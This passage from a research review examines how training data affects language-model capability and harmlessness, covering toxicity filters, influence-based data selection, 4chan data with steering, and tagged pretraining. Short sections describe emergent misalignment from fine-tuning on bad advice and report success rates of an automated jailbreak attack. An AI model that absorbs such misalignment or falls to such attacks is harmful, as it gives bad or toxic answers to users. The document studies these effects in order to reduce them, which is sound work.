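Removing up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by only 10% at most. Removing half cut toxicity by 33% and worsened perplexity by 21%, the figures Matlin and colleagues cite, and it also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA by 13%. From these figures alone, one might conclude that the same text produces both toxic output and skill.

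The experiment cannot support that conclusion because Coalson and colleagues describe no control in which they removed the same number of documents at random. The loss of skill may be due only to the smaller corpus.

Another of their tests suggests that the amount of text affects skill. They used the toxicity classifier to filter the corpus and replaced the rejected documents with clean text to keep the corpus the same size. This cut the main toxicity score by 39%, more than removing half the corpus had. Perplexity improved slightly, and LAMBADA accuracy fell from 45% to 44%. The comparison favours the filter because the same classifier judged the output, but it shows that toxicity can fall a lot with little loss of skill.

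Coalson and colleagues removed toxic passages from the text they used to measure perplexity and LAMBADA accuracy, so all these skill results measure only how well the models predict inoffensive English. They do not show whether a model became worse at predicting or recognising abuse, which would matter to a developer of moderation tools.

### Separating toxicity from ordinary English

Coalson and colleagues traced the failure partly to their choice of f. Predicting a toxic sentence requires grammar, punctuation and common words as well as knowledge of toxicity, so documents that taught ordinary English received high toxicity scores. Removing those documents would probably damage skill, which makes the two objectives look more opposed than they are.

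The remedy was to calculate a second average gradient from harmless continuations and subtract it from the toxic one, which changes only ∇f in the influence formula. Suppose a news article raises the log-probability of both toxic and harmless continuations by 3 units, while a stream of insults raises that of toxic continuations by 2 and leaves that of harmless ones unchanged. The article looks worse under the original f, with a score of 3 against 2. After the subtraction, the article scores 0 and the insults score 2.

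The other problem was that a long document may contain one abusive comment among pages of harmless text. A document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its influence can also be split by token. The researchers scored every token and marked those in the top 1% as toxic. They then ranked documents by the number and total score of their marked tokens, because an isolated high score is often a false alarm. Working down this ranking, they selected each marked token and its neighbour on each side until they had 2% of the corpus.

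They left these tokens in the training text but reversed their effect on the loss, so that training lowered their probability instead of raising it as it did for other tokens. The table shows the results for three models trained on the same billion tokens. The toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is that of the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. Lower perplexity is better.

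| Model | Training | Toxicity | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Ordinary | 0.557 | 25.84 | 45.0% |
| Pythia-160M | Toxicity filter | 0.339 | 25.63 | 44.0% |
| Pythia-160M | IF-Guide | 0.101 | 26.77 | 43.3% |
| Pythia-1B | Ordinary | 0.585 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | Toxicity filter | 0.375 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| Pythia-1B | IF-Guide | 0.118 | 22.22 | 46.4% |
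| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 0.584 | 17.83 | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Toxicity filter | 0.371 | 17.74 | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IF-Guide | 0.127 | 23.01 | 44.5% |

The full method, IF-Guide, cut toxicity by about four-fifths in every case. Perplexity rose by only 4% for the smallest model, but by 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. Coalson and colleagues suspect that a billion tokens is too little text for the larger models. They may be right, but they did not test this by training on more.

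The performance lost under the full method is weak evidence of the selected text's value, because penalising a token is different from leaving it out. An additional test isolated the effect of leaving tokens out by training a Pythia model with 410 million parameters with the penalty set to zero, so that the selected tokens served only as context for later ones. Toxicity fell from 0.57 to 0.30, while perplexity stayed at 20.8 and LAMBADA accuracy at about 48%. For this model, those 2% of tokens had a clearly negative value for harmlessness and almost no measurable value for the skills tested. With the penalty, toxicity fell further, to 0.14, but perplexity rose to 21.9.

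Part of the apparent conflict in the document-removal experiment therefore came from scoring whole documents against a target that mixed toxicity with ordinary English. Matlin and colleagues likewise attribute the failed removal to a mismatch between the size of the unit scored and the size of the toxic passage. They add that the study leaves open whether the method would outperform a low-compute token classifier, such as those others have used to filter medical text, once the compute needed to calculate influence is included.

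Penalising the text after pretraining also reduced the loss of skill. When Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with IF-Guide, toxicity fell by a factor of three to five, while perplexity rose by no more than 0.5% and LAMBADA accuracy fell by no more than 1.4%.

Coalson and colleagues consider the method too expensive for commercial models at present. They needed 7.5 hours on one H100 processor to score a billion tokens with a 160-million-parameter model. At that rate, scoring Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would take about 44,000 processor-hours, which a large developer could afford. It is unclear whether such a small model can identify the right tokens for a very large one. In their tests, the larger model was at most about 7.5 times the size of the scoring model.

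### Broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning

Toxicity is a narrow kind of bad behavior, and a word list can detect much of it. Two 2026 studies examine emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad example, such as faulty medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions, as graded by another language model. To score the training examples, the researchers sampled several answers to each question and defined f so that good and bad answers had opposite signs. Like the subtraction in IF-Guide, this cancels whatever good and bad answers have in common, such as being written in English.

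Unlike Coalson and colleagues, they ran a random control. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They trained each version 12 times with different random choices, so the differences are less likely to be due to chance.

They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether text is harmful. Removing the 20% it rated most harmful did not significantly change misalignment, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%. Influence therefore better identified which bad examples mattered, although WildGuard's probabilities were never designed to rank examples that are all harmful.

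Filtering by judged content worked better when the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard could then separate the two almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence. Pretraining corpora resemble this mixed case more closely, since most of their text is harmless. A content classifier may therefore find most of the harmful text in a web corpus, even if it cannot identify which harmful pages matter most.

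Some examples may have had high influence because models learn well from them in general. When the researchers trained only on the least influential fifth, misalignment fell on career questions too, from about 95% to just under 80%. The rankings also depended on the model. The rank correlation between repeated fine-tunings of the same model was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice.

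In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), the objective f measures how strongly the model's internal activity points in a direction associated with a trait such as "evil", rather than the probability of a particular answer. Ordinary influence functions with a single answer as the target tended to favour training examples on the same topic. For a violent answer that mentioned identity checks and speech laws, they highlighted text about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence highlighted text about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

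To test both methods, the researchers removed the highest-scoring examples from four fine-tuning datasets, each half bad examples and half ordinary ones, and trained again. Concept Influence reduced the trait more than ordinary influence functions did. A simpler method, which needs much less compute because it only measures how strongly an example activates the trait direction, often worked nearly as well, but it sometimes failed when the training examples looked unlike the behaviour, as with mathematics solutions containing mistakes.

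Kowal and colleagues also measured both skill and conduct using OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a base model on the full collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. When they trained only on the 5% of examples that the low-compute method rated safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions and only 0.8 for evil. Selecting for safety did not reduce measured skill, perhaps because a small sample is enough to teach a base model the format of a conversation.

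These findings may not transfer to pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has concepts such as villainy and bad advice, and a few hundred examples may only make the model use them more. Pretraining has to build those concepts, and the text that builds them may differ from the text that later triggers them. The studies also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so their gradients cover only a small part of what pretraining alters. The fine-tuning datasets were also small, with a few thousand examples usually in a single format, whereas pretraining uses billions of web pages.

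### The comparison still to be made

No study appears to have ranked the documents of one pretraining corpus by both skill and harmlessness and reported how closely the two rankings agree. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on both kinds of objective, but with different data. It uses web text for selecting by skill, and 10,000 chat examples mixed with fewer than 100 unsafe ones for detecting toxicity. The methods became much worse at detecting unsafe examples when the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests. A ranking that confuses refusals with abuse would score text that teaches harmlessness as if it reduced it.

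The missing comparison would take fairly little extra compute for anyone already calculating influence scores. Most of the compute goes into the gradients for the corpus, and a second objective only requires another ∇f. Engstrom et al. and Yu et al. both selected text for LAMBADA, and Coalson et al. tested their models on it. A researcher could score the same billion tokens of OpenWebText for LAMBADA and for toxicity with the same small model.

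To compare how training text ranks for skill and for toxicity, a researcher would have to use the same attribution method for both rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Rankings from methods that used different kinds of information, such as gradients and text similarity, were generally only weakly correlated, even when the objective was the same. If a researcher used gradients to rank text for skill and a similarity score to rank it for toxicity, the rankings could differ just because the methods did.

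The choice of toxicity target would also matter. Without the subtraction that Coalson and colleagues introduced, the measured correlation between skill and harmlessness would probably be too low, because text that teaches ordinary English also makes toxic sentences more predictable. Even two reasonable definitions of the same trait can give different rankings. On three of Kowal and colleagues' four datasets, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45.

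## Pretraining runs with quality filters and toxicity filters

Researchers have used ablations to compare how large blocks of text, though not single documents, affect a model's skill and harmlessness. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports the first experiment of this kind, in which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age of the text, the filters or the mix of sources.

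### Two filters and their opposites

The text came from two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 is a collection of web pages that Engstrom and colleagues also used. The Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, scientific papers, code and court opinions. The standard version of C4 leaves out pages containing words on a list of obscenities, but Longpre and colleagues kept those pages so they could test the effect of removing them.

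The quality filter was the classifier that Google used for PaLM. It scores each page from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality), based on how closely the page's words resemble those in Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The researchers removed pages scoring above a threshold of 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7. For toxicity they used the Perspective API, a classifier trained on forum comments that annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats or attacks on identity groups. It also scores text from 0 to 1, and they tried five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tested two inverse filters, one removing the highest-quality pages and the other removing the least toxic.

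They then tested each model in three ways. To measure general skill, they fine-tuned it on one set of questions and tested it on 27 others, covering subjects from Wikipedia articles to biomedicine. To measure how well it recognized toxicity, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples and tested how well it separated offensive from harmless text. To measure toxic output, they gave the model sentence openings without fine-tuning it, sampled 25 or 50 continuations of each, and scored them with Perspective.

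The table shows the percentage change from a model trained on unfiltered C4. An increase is better in the skill and recognition columns but worse in the last column.

| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, 0.975 | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Quality, 0.95 | 84% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
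| Quality, 0.7 | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Toxicity, 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Toxicity, 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity, 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

According to the published settings, all the large models trained for about 185 billion tokens. Those with smaller corpora therefore trained on less varied text and repeated more of it.

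### Quality filtering and toxic output

All four quality filters raised question-answering scores, including the strictest, which removed more than half of the text. They also raised toxic output by 7 to 11%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that low-quality pages had negative value for skill but positive value for harmlessness.

The evidence about harmlessness is weaker than it looks in the table. Removing the best pages raised toxic output about as much as removing the worst. Pages of middling quality may be the most toxic, but an unusually low score for the unfiltered model would also make every filtered model look worse. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4. On prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.4% of continuations were toxic in one set and 3.9% in the other. The table uses the lower set as the baseline for the quality filters. Against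 the higher set, their effect on toxic output shrinks to between 3 and 6%, and some of that could be chance because each filter had only one training run.

### Toxicity filtering, skill and recognition

The results for toxicity filtering are more convincing, because each stricter threshold lowered toxic output further. The strictest halved it, but also lowered performance in question answering by 2.7% and in recognising toxicity by 5.2%. The pattern was similar on the Pile, where the same threshold lowered toxic output by 31% and recognition by 2.7%. The obscenity list was less selective, removing 21% of C4 to reduce toxic output about as much as Perspective did by removing 14%.

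As in Coalson and colleagues' filter test, these reductions may be somewhat overstated, because Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the models' output.

Although each filter alone trades skill against harmlessness, a developer may be able to improve both by combining filters. If their effects added up, the lightest quality filter and the 0.7 toxicity filter together would raise question-answering scores by 1.3% and cut toxic output by about a sixth. Longpre and colleagues did not train such a model, and the effects of removing two groups of documents often do not add up.

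Longpre and colleagues applied an inverse toxicity filter to C4, removing the least toxic 8% and so raising the share of toxic text in the remainder. The resulting model was the best at recognising toxic text on every dataset they used, but it was also more prone to producing it. A company building a moderation tool would therefore value toxic text very differently from one that publishes a base model for general use. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers favour recognition during pretraining and reduce toxic output later, but the success of this approach depends on how well post-training can suppress that output.

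### Comparing whole sources

The researchers applied leave-one-out valuation to whole sources in the Pile, sorting them into nine groups and training a model without each group in turn. In the table, a positive number always means that the source helped, with signs reversed where necessary. OpenWeb consists of pages linked from popular Reddit posts, and the social group includes chat logs, emails and subtitles.

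| Source | Share of the Pile | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | 4.8 | 1.9 | −2.1 |
| Books | 6.9% | 2.7 | 1.3 | −6.2 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | 1.4 | 1.5 | −5.2 |
| Biomedical papers | 14.9% | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Legal | 9.0% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
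| Other academic | 12.9% | −0.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Social | 1.2% | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The three sources most valuable for skill were also the three worst for harmlessness. Relative to their share of the corpus, books contributed about twice as much to question answering as Common Crawl did, but they were also the worst source for harmlessness.

Kendall's correlation between the question-answering and harmlessness columns is −0.39. Between question answering and recognition, which are both capability measures, it is 0.69, so these two rank the sources much more alike. Other pairs of skills agree far less, so 0.69 alone seems a poor baseline for comparing skill with safety. For example, the sources' values for questions about Wikipedia and for biomedical questions have a correlation of −0.25, mainly because biomedical papers matter a great deal for the biomedical questions and hardly at all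 for the Wikipedia ones.

With only nine sources, two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation of 0.27 or more in either direction, so the −0.39 is only suggestive. The results for the top three sources are better evidence of a conflict than the ranking as a whole.

### Why toxic text can score well for quality

Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores on average than documents with low toxicity scores. The toxic documents were also longer, at 2.5 times the average length in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile.

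Books may explain this. They had the longest and most readable documents in the Pile, and contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. A novel with a brutal scene is still carefully edited prose, and its vocabulary resembles that of other books, so a quality filter will tend to keep it. A toxicity filter may discard the whole novel, including hundreds of pages of harmless narrative. Real corpora therefore contain documents like the violent novel in the earlier invented example, with a high value for skill and a negative value for harmlessness.

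This explains the downside of toxicity filtering better than it explains why quality filtering would raise toxic output. When the researchers grouped documents by quality instead, high-quality and low-quality text hardly differed in toxicity. They conclude that a single quality score cannot account for the effect.

The experiment has other limits. Perspective sometimes marks neutral text as toxic, and its scores reflect its annotators' judgements. Its behaviour can also change over time, which makes exact replication difficult. The models were small by current standards. Skill was measured after fine-tuning for a particular task, but toxic output was measured in the base model, so the two measurements describe different versions of each model, and neither describes a finished assistant.

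### What a quality filter selects

Comparing a capability ranking with a harmlessness ranking assumes that the capability ranking is reasonably stable, but later work on quality filters gives reasons to doubt that it is.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) examined the usual explanation for why these filters work, that they find web pages resembling a trusted reference set. They trained classifiers with several reference sets, used each to select pages from a large web corpus, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the selections. Stricter selection generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most reference sets, the models' loss on the reference text fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text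 worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

The reason lies in what the classifier learns. If p(x) is how common a document like x is in the reference set and q(x) is how common it is on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

s(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose tutorials make up 10% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while worked exam solutions make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The filter scores tutorials at 0.5 and exam solutions at 0.95, even though tutorials are five times as common in the reference set. A strict filter therefore keeps only text that resembles the least web-like part of the reference set, which in these experiments happened to be the part closest to the benchmark questions.

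A model trained on the pages such a filter selects can outscore one trained on the filter's own reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to select a fifth of the web corpus, and a model trained on that fifth scored 50.1%. They then used the same fifth as the reference set for a second classifier. A model trained on the top 1% of pages selected by the second classifier, with the same amount of training, scored 53.8%.

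They also tested whether the filter finds text that is better in general. If it did, a model trained on the selected pages should predict rejected text better than a model trained on rejected text does. This mostly happened when they made "bad" text by shuffling the words of ordinary documents, but not when the quality filter decided which text was bad. They conclude that the filter mainly makes the training data more similar to common benchmarks.

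Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested how quality classifiers rank benchmark questions while building *GAPERON*, a family of French and English models. They hid 35 questions from three benchmarks, with their solutions, among almost 100,000 web documents and ranked everything with four classifiers. One of these, the DCLM classifier, was trained on chatbot instructions and plain-language forum answers, much like the classifier used for Olmo 3. It placed every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K, two of the benchmarks, in the top 5% of documents. If a benchmark question has leaked onto the web, a developer who keeps only that top 5% makes it about twenty times as common in the training data, so some of the model's measured skill may be memorization of the test.

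Godey and colleagues' own classifier did not favour the benchmark questions in this way. They had trained it on a language model's ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. Another language model rated the writing of the resulting Gaperon models above that of comparable models, but Gaperon's benchmark scores were disappointing. The filter may not be the main cause of the low scores, since the team had limited compute and made several unusual technical choices. In a short trial, 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on text chosen by their classifier did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on text selected for educational value.

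A developer could reasonably define capability as benchmark accuracy, prediction of trusted text or good writing, and each definition could lead to a different choice of filter. Longpre and colleagues found a conflict between capability and harmlessness when capability was measured by question answering, but that conflict may not hold under the other definitions.

### How the value of low-quality text changes with scale

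The value of low-quality text also depends on the size of the model and the length of training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM procedure, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as necessary, and compared the lowest losses the models could reach on three other text collections.

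At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results, but with enough training it overtook all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking most of the filtered versions.

Large models could even learn from deliberately corrupted text. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better when documents with their words in random order were added to its training data than it did without them. The exception was the largest amount of shuffled text, where the model's loss was still falling when training stopped. A shuffled document about France still contains both "Paris" and "France", so the model may still learn something from it.

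In these results, low-quality text improves capability, whereas Longpre and colleagues found that it reduces it. When compute is scarce, every poor page takes the place of a better one, but when compute is plentiful and good text is scarce, it takes the place of another repetition of a good page that the model has already learned from. Longpre and colleagues' finding may therefore apply only to models with limited compute.

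No developer is likely to reach this point soon with the whole web. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their full pool of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on data from one common filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the largest pretraining run in the estimate they cite. The projection goes far beyond their experiments, which used samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and it concerns the loss of a base model without post-training.

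They did not measure toxicity or any other kind of safety. If Longpre and colleagues were right that low-quality pages make a model slightly less toxic, then at very large scale those pages would help with both objectives. But as good text becomes scarcer relative to compute, a toxicity filter that discards 39% of a corpus to halve toxic output would probably reduce the model's skill more.

### Losing toxicity or losing text

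Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity filtering may have reduced question-answering scores simply because it left less data. They did not test this by removing the same amount of text at random.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on a research corpus in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences significantly reduced social bias and slightly reduced performance. As a control, dropping the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance equally but had less effect on bias, so the toxic sentences had contributed to performance, but no more than other sentences would have. When a language model instead rewrote the toxic sentences in inoffensive language, performance rose slightly but bias fell only a little.

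Coalson and colleagues' results fit this reading, since replacing toxic documents with clean text barely changed their skill measures. Toxic text therefore appears to be worth about as much for general skill as the text that could replace it. A developer with plenty of spare clean text would lose little by filtering, but one who had to repeat old text would lose more.

The inverse toxicity filter is some evidence against this, because removing the least toxic pages raised question-answering scores by 1.7%. But that was a single run, and many of the least toxic pages may be uninformative. The effect on recognition is easier to believe, since a model can hardly learn what abuse looks like without seeing any. Here the same data does help on one measure and hurt on the other, because examples of abuse teach a model both to recognise it and to produce it.

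### Filtering unsafe images at no measured cost

An experiment with image generators shows that safety and quality can have little effect on each other. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on sets of captioned images with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe images. The table shows the four models trained on about 8 million images. Image quality is measured by Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure of how much generated images differ from real photographs, so lower is better.

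| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 |

Unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe training images, but image quality hardly changed. Measures of how well images matched their captions and how much people would like them showed no consistent change either. On ordinary prompts, every model produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, so the share of unsafe training images mattered only when someone was trying to elicit unsafe output.

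The contrast with Longpre and colleagues is partly a matter of how much data the filters removed. Removing every unsafe picture took out only 1.2% of the original image collection, whereas the strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of C4. Lighter toxicity filters, which removed 2 to 5% of the text, also changed question-answering scores by less than 1%. In addition, the image quality tests used everyday captions, so they would not reveal whether the filtered model had become worse at drawing a wound for a medical textbook, the closest equivalent to losing the ability to recognise abuse.

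Friedrich and colleagues also found that the effect of unsafe training images depended on the rest of the collection. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the collection held 7.94 million images, compared with 26.2% when it held 1 million. Doubling the length of training while keeping the share of unsafe images fixed made almost no difference. Adding safe images can therefore reduce unsafe output without removing any unsafe images, at least when the amount of training stays the same.

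Filtering had limited effect even where it had few drawbacks. Keeping only images that four classifiers all judged safe, instead of relying on one classifier, reduced unsafe output across all 10,000 prompts only from 16.6% to 13.6%, perhaps because the model could combine harmless elements into something harmful.

Later training also reduced the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive images, all of which the four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe output rose in every model. At full scale, it rose most in the model trained on no unsafe images, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points, so about 70% of the advantage from filtering remained. However, the filtered model was now almost as unsafe as the most contaminated one had been before fine-tuning.

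## Does toxic text help once the model is post-trained?

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output in base models, but most people use models only after post-training. Text that makes a base model more toxic could still be worth keeping if it makes post-training easier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Adding toxic text to the pretraining data made their models more toxic before steering or fine-tuning but less toxic afterward.

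### Why a rare concept is hard to remove

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and pushing the activations along that direction makes the concept more or less prominent in the output. A model has more concepts than dimensions, however, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

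Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j other than i

Each direction v has length 1, so the overlap is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for directions along the same line. Suppose toxicity and medical vocabulary have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the activations 5 units away from toxicity then also moves them 4 units along the medical direction, which may make the model worse at discussing illness. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 1 unit.

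Li and colleagues first studied entanglement in a tiny network with four dimensions. Three artificial sources each produced four distinct sequences of symbols, so the network had 12 concepts to represent. The largest overlap among 12 directions in four dimensions can't fall below about 0.43, and entanglement in the trained networks was typically around 0.8. Sequences from a source that supplied much less text than the others were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards the average as that source's share rose.

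Toxic text may be so rare in carefully cleaned web pages that a model trained on them represents toxicity poorly. Suppressing toxicity would then damage the model's other abilities.

### Olmo models with rising shares of 4chan

To test this on a real language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens from C4. They kept that text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until they made up 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the data. They trained each version twice with different random choices.

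Adding 4chan posts had little effect on the models' general capabilities. With total tokens held constant, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% without 4chan data to 32.8% with 20% 4chan data, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would score 25%. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51 or 52%. The models became steadily better at recognising toxic statements, as Longpre and colleagues would have predicted.

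The researchers then looked for toxicity inside the models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They trained one probe for each of the network's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between words. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none. But more heads in the 4chan model reached high accuracy, and the steering method relies on those heads. Neither result measures entanglement, because a probe can separate toxic from harmless text along a direction that still overlaps with other concepts.

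### Toxicity before and after treatment

Li and colleagues mainly used inference-time intervention, a form of steering that shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it writes. They applied it to the 30 attention heads with the most accurate probes, at one of three strengths. They also tried prompting the model to avoid toxic content, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

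The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from Perspective, the classifier that Longpre and colleagues used. ToxiGen is a collection of harmless and hateful statements about 13 social groups. The loss is measured on ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
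|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

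If utility is the negative of the toxicity score, the 4chan posts have a value of about −8 on ToxiGen and −15 on RealToxicityPrompts in the untreated model. Their value is positive on both tests after every treatment, and with weak steering it is 20 on ToxiGen and 5 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering also raises its loss more than the clean model's. Under strong steering, the 4chan model's loss is 3.23, which corresponds to a perplexity of 25, compared with 14 before steering. It is fairer to compare the models at a similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model then still has a large advantage, scoring 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scores 19.8 at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage disappears, with the 4chan model scoring 14.3 and the clean model 13.3 at those same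 losses.

The DPO results are better evidence for the practical claim. Developers commonly use preference training, and after it the 4chan model was much less toxic than the clean model on both tests, with almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning produced a benefit of only about two points.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, but with only 200 prompts, that gap could be due to chance.

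### Where the benefit stops

Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then began to rise again but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan. DPO gave a similar curve. On RealToxicityPrompts the score was 29.7 with no 4chan, 13.0 at 10%, 13.2 at 15% and 16.0 at 20%. Adding 4chan posts therefore had positive value after post-training up to a share of 10%, but negative value from 10 to 20%. Even with the post-training method fixed, whether another post would help depended on how much 4chan data was already in the mix, not just on the post's source.

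Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share of toxic text by experiment. They also call their work a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, which is too strong a claim given that they tested one model size and one source of abuse. 4chan posts have a distinctive style, so a model may learn to separate them from web pages without learning much about toxicity in general. Insults scattered through otherwise ordinary pages might not produce such a clear direction. C4 was also unusually clean because of its obscenity filter. Because the researchers added the posts to a fixed amount of C4, their toxicity results do not show what happens when toxic text replaces better text.

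The remedies were also fairly weak. DPO lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score only from 41.4 to 38.9, probably because the preference data targeted general answer quality rather than toxicity. Post-training aimed directly at toxic output might bring both models' scores close to zero, in which case including the 4chan posts would make little difference.

Further training doesn't always turn the harm from unsafe data into a benefit. The image generator that Friedrich and colleagues trained without unsafe pictures was still the safest after fine-tuning. That fine-tuning didn't use what a model had learned about unsafe pictures, whereas steering depends on that kind of learning. The benefit of toxic text also goes only to people who use the steered model.

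### Tagging toxic text

A developer can also label toxic text in the pretraining data. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. They trained the model on all the sentences, then prompted it with the "good" marker to generate text.

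In models with 124 million parameters, the markers cut the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on LAMBADA was slightly higher than with ordinary training. Filtering out the most toxic documents and repeating the others also reduced toxicity substantially, but it lowered LAMBADA accuracy. The toxic documents therefore helped capability somewhat, at least compared with repeating clean ones, and the markers kept that benefit while preventing most of the toxicity.

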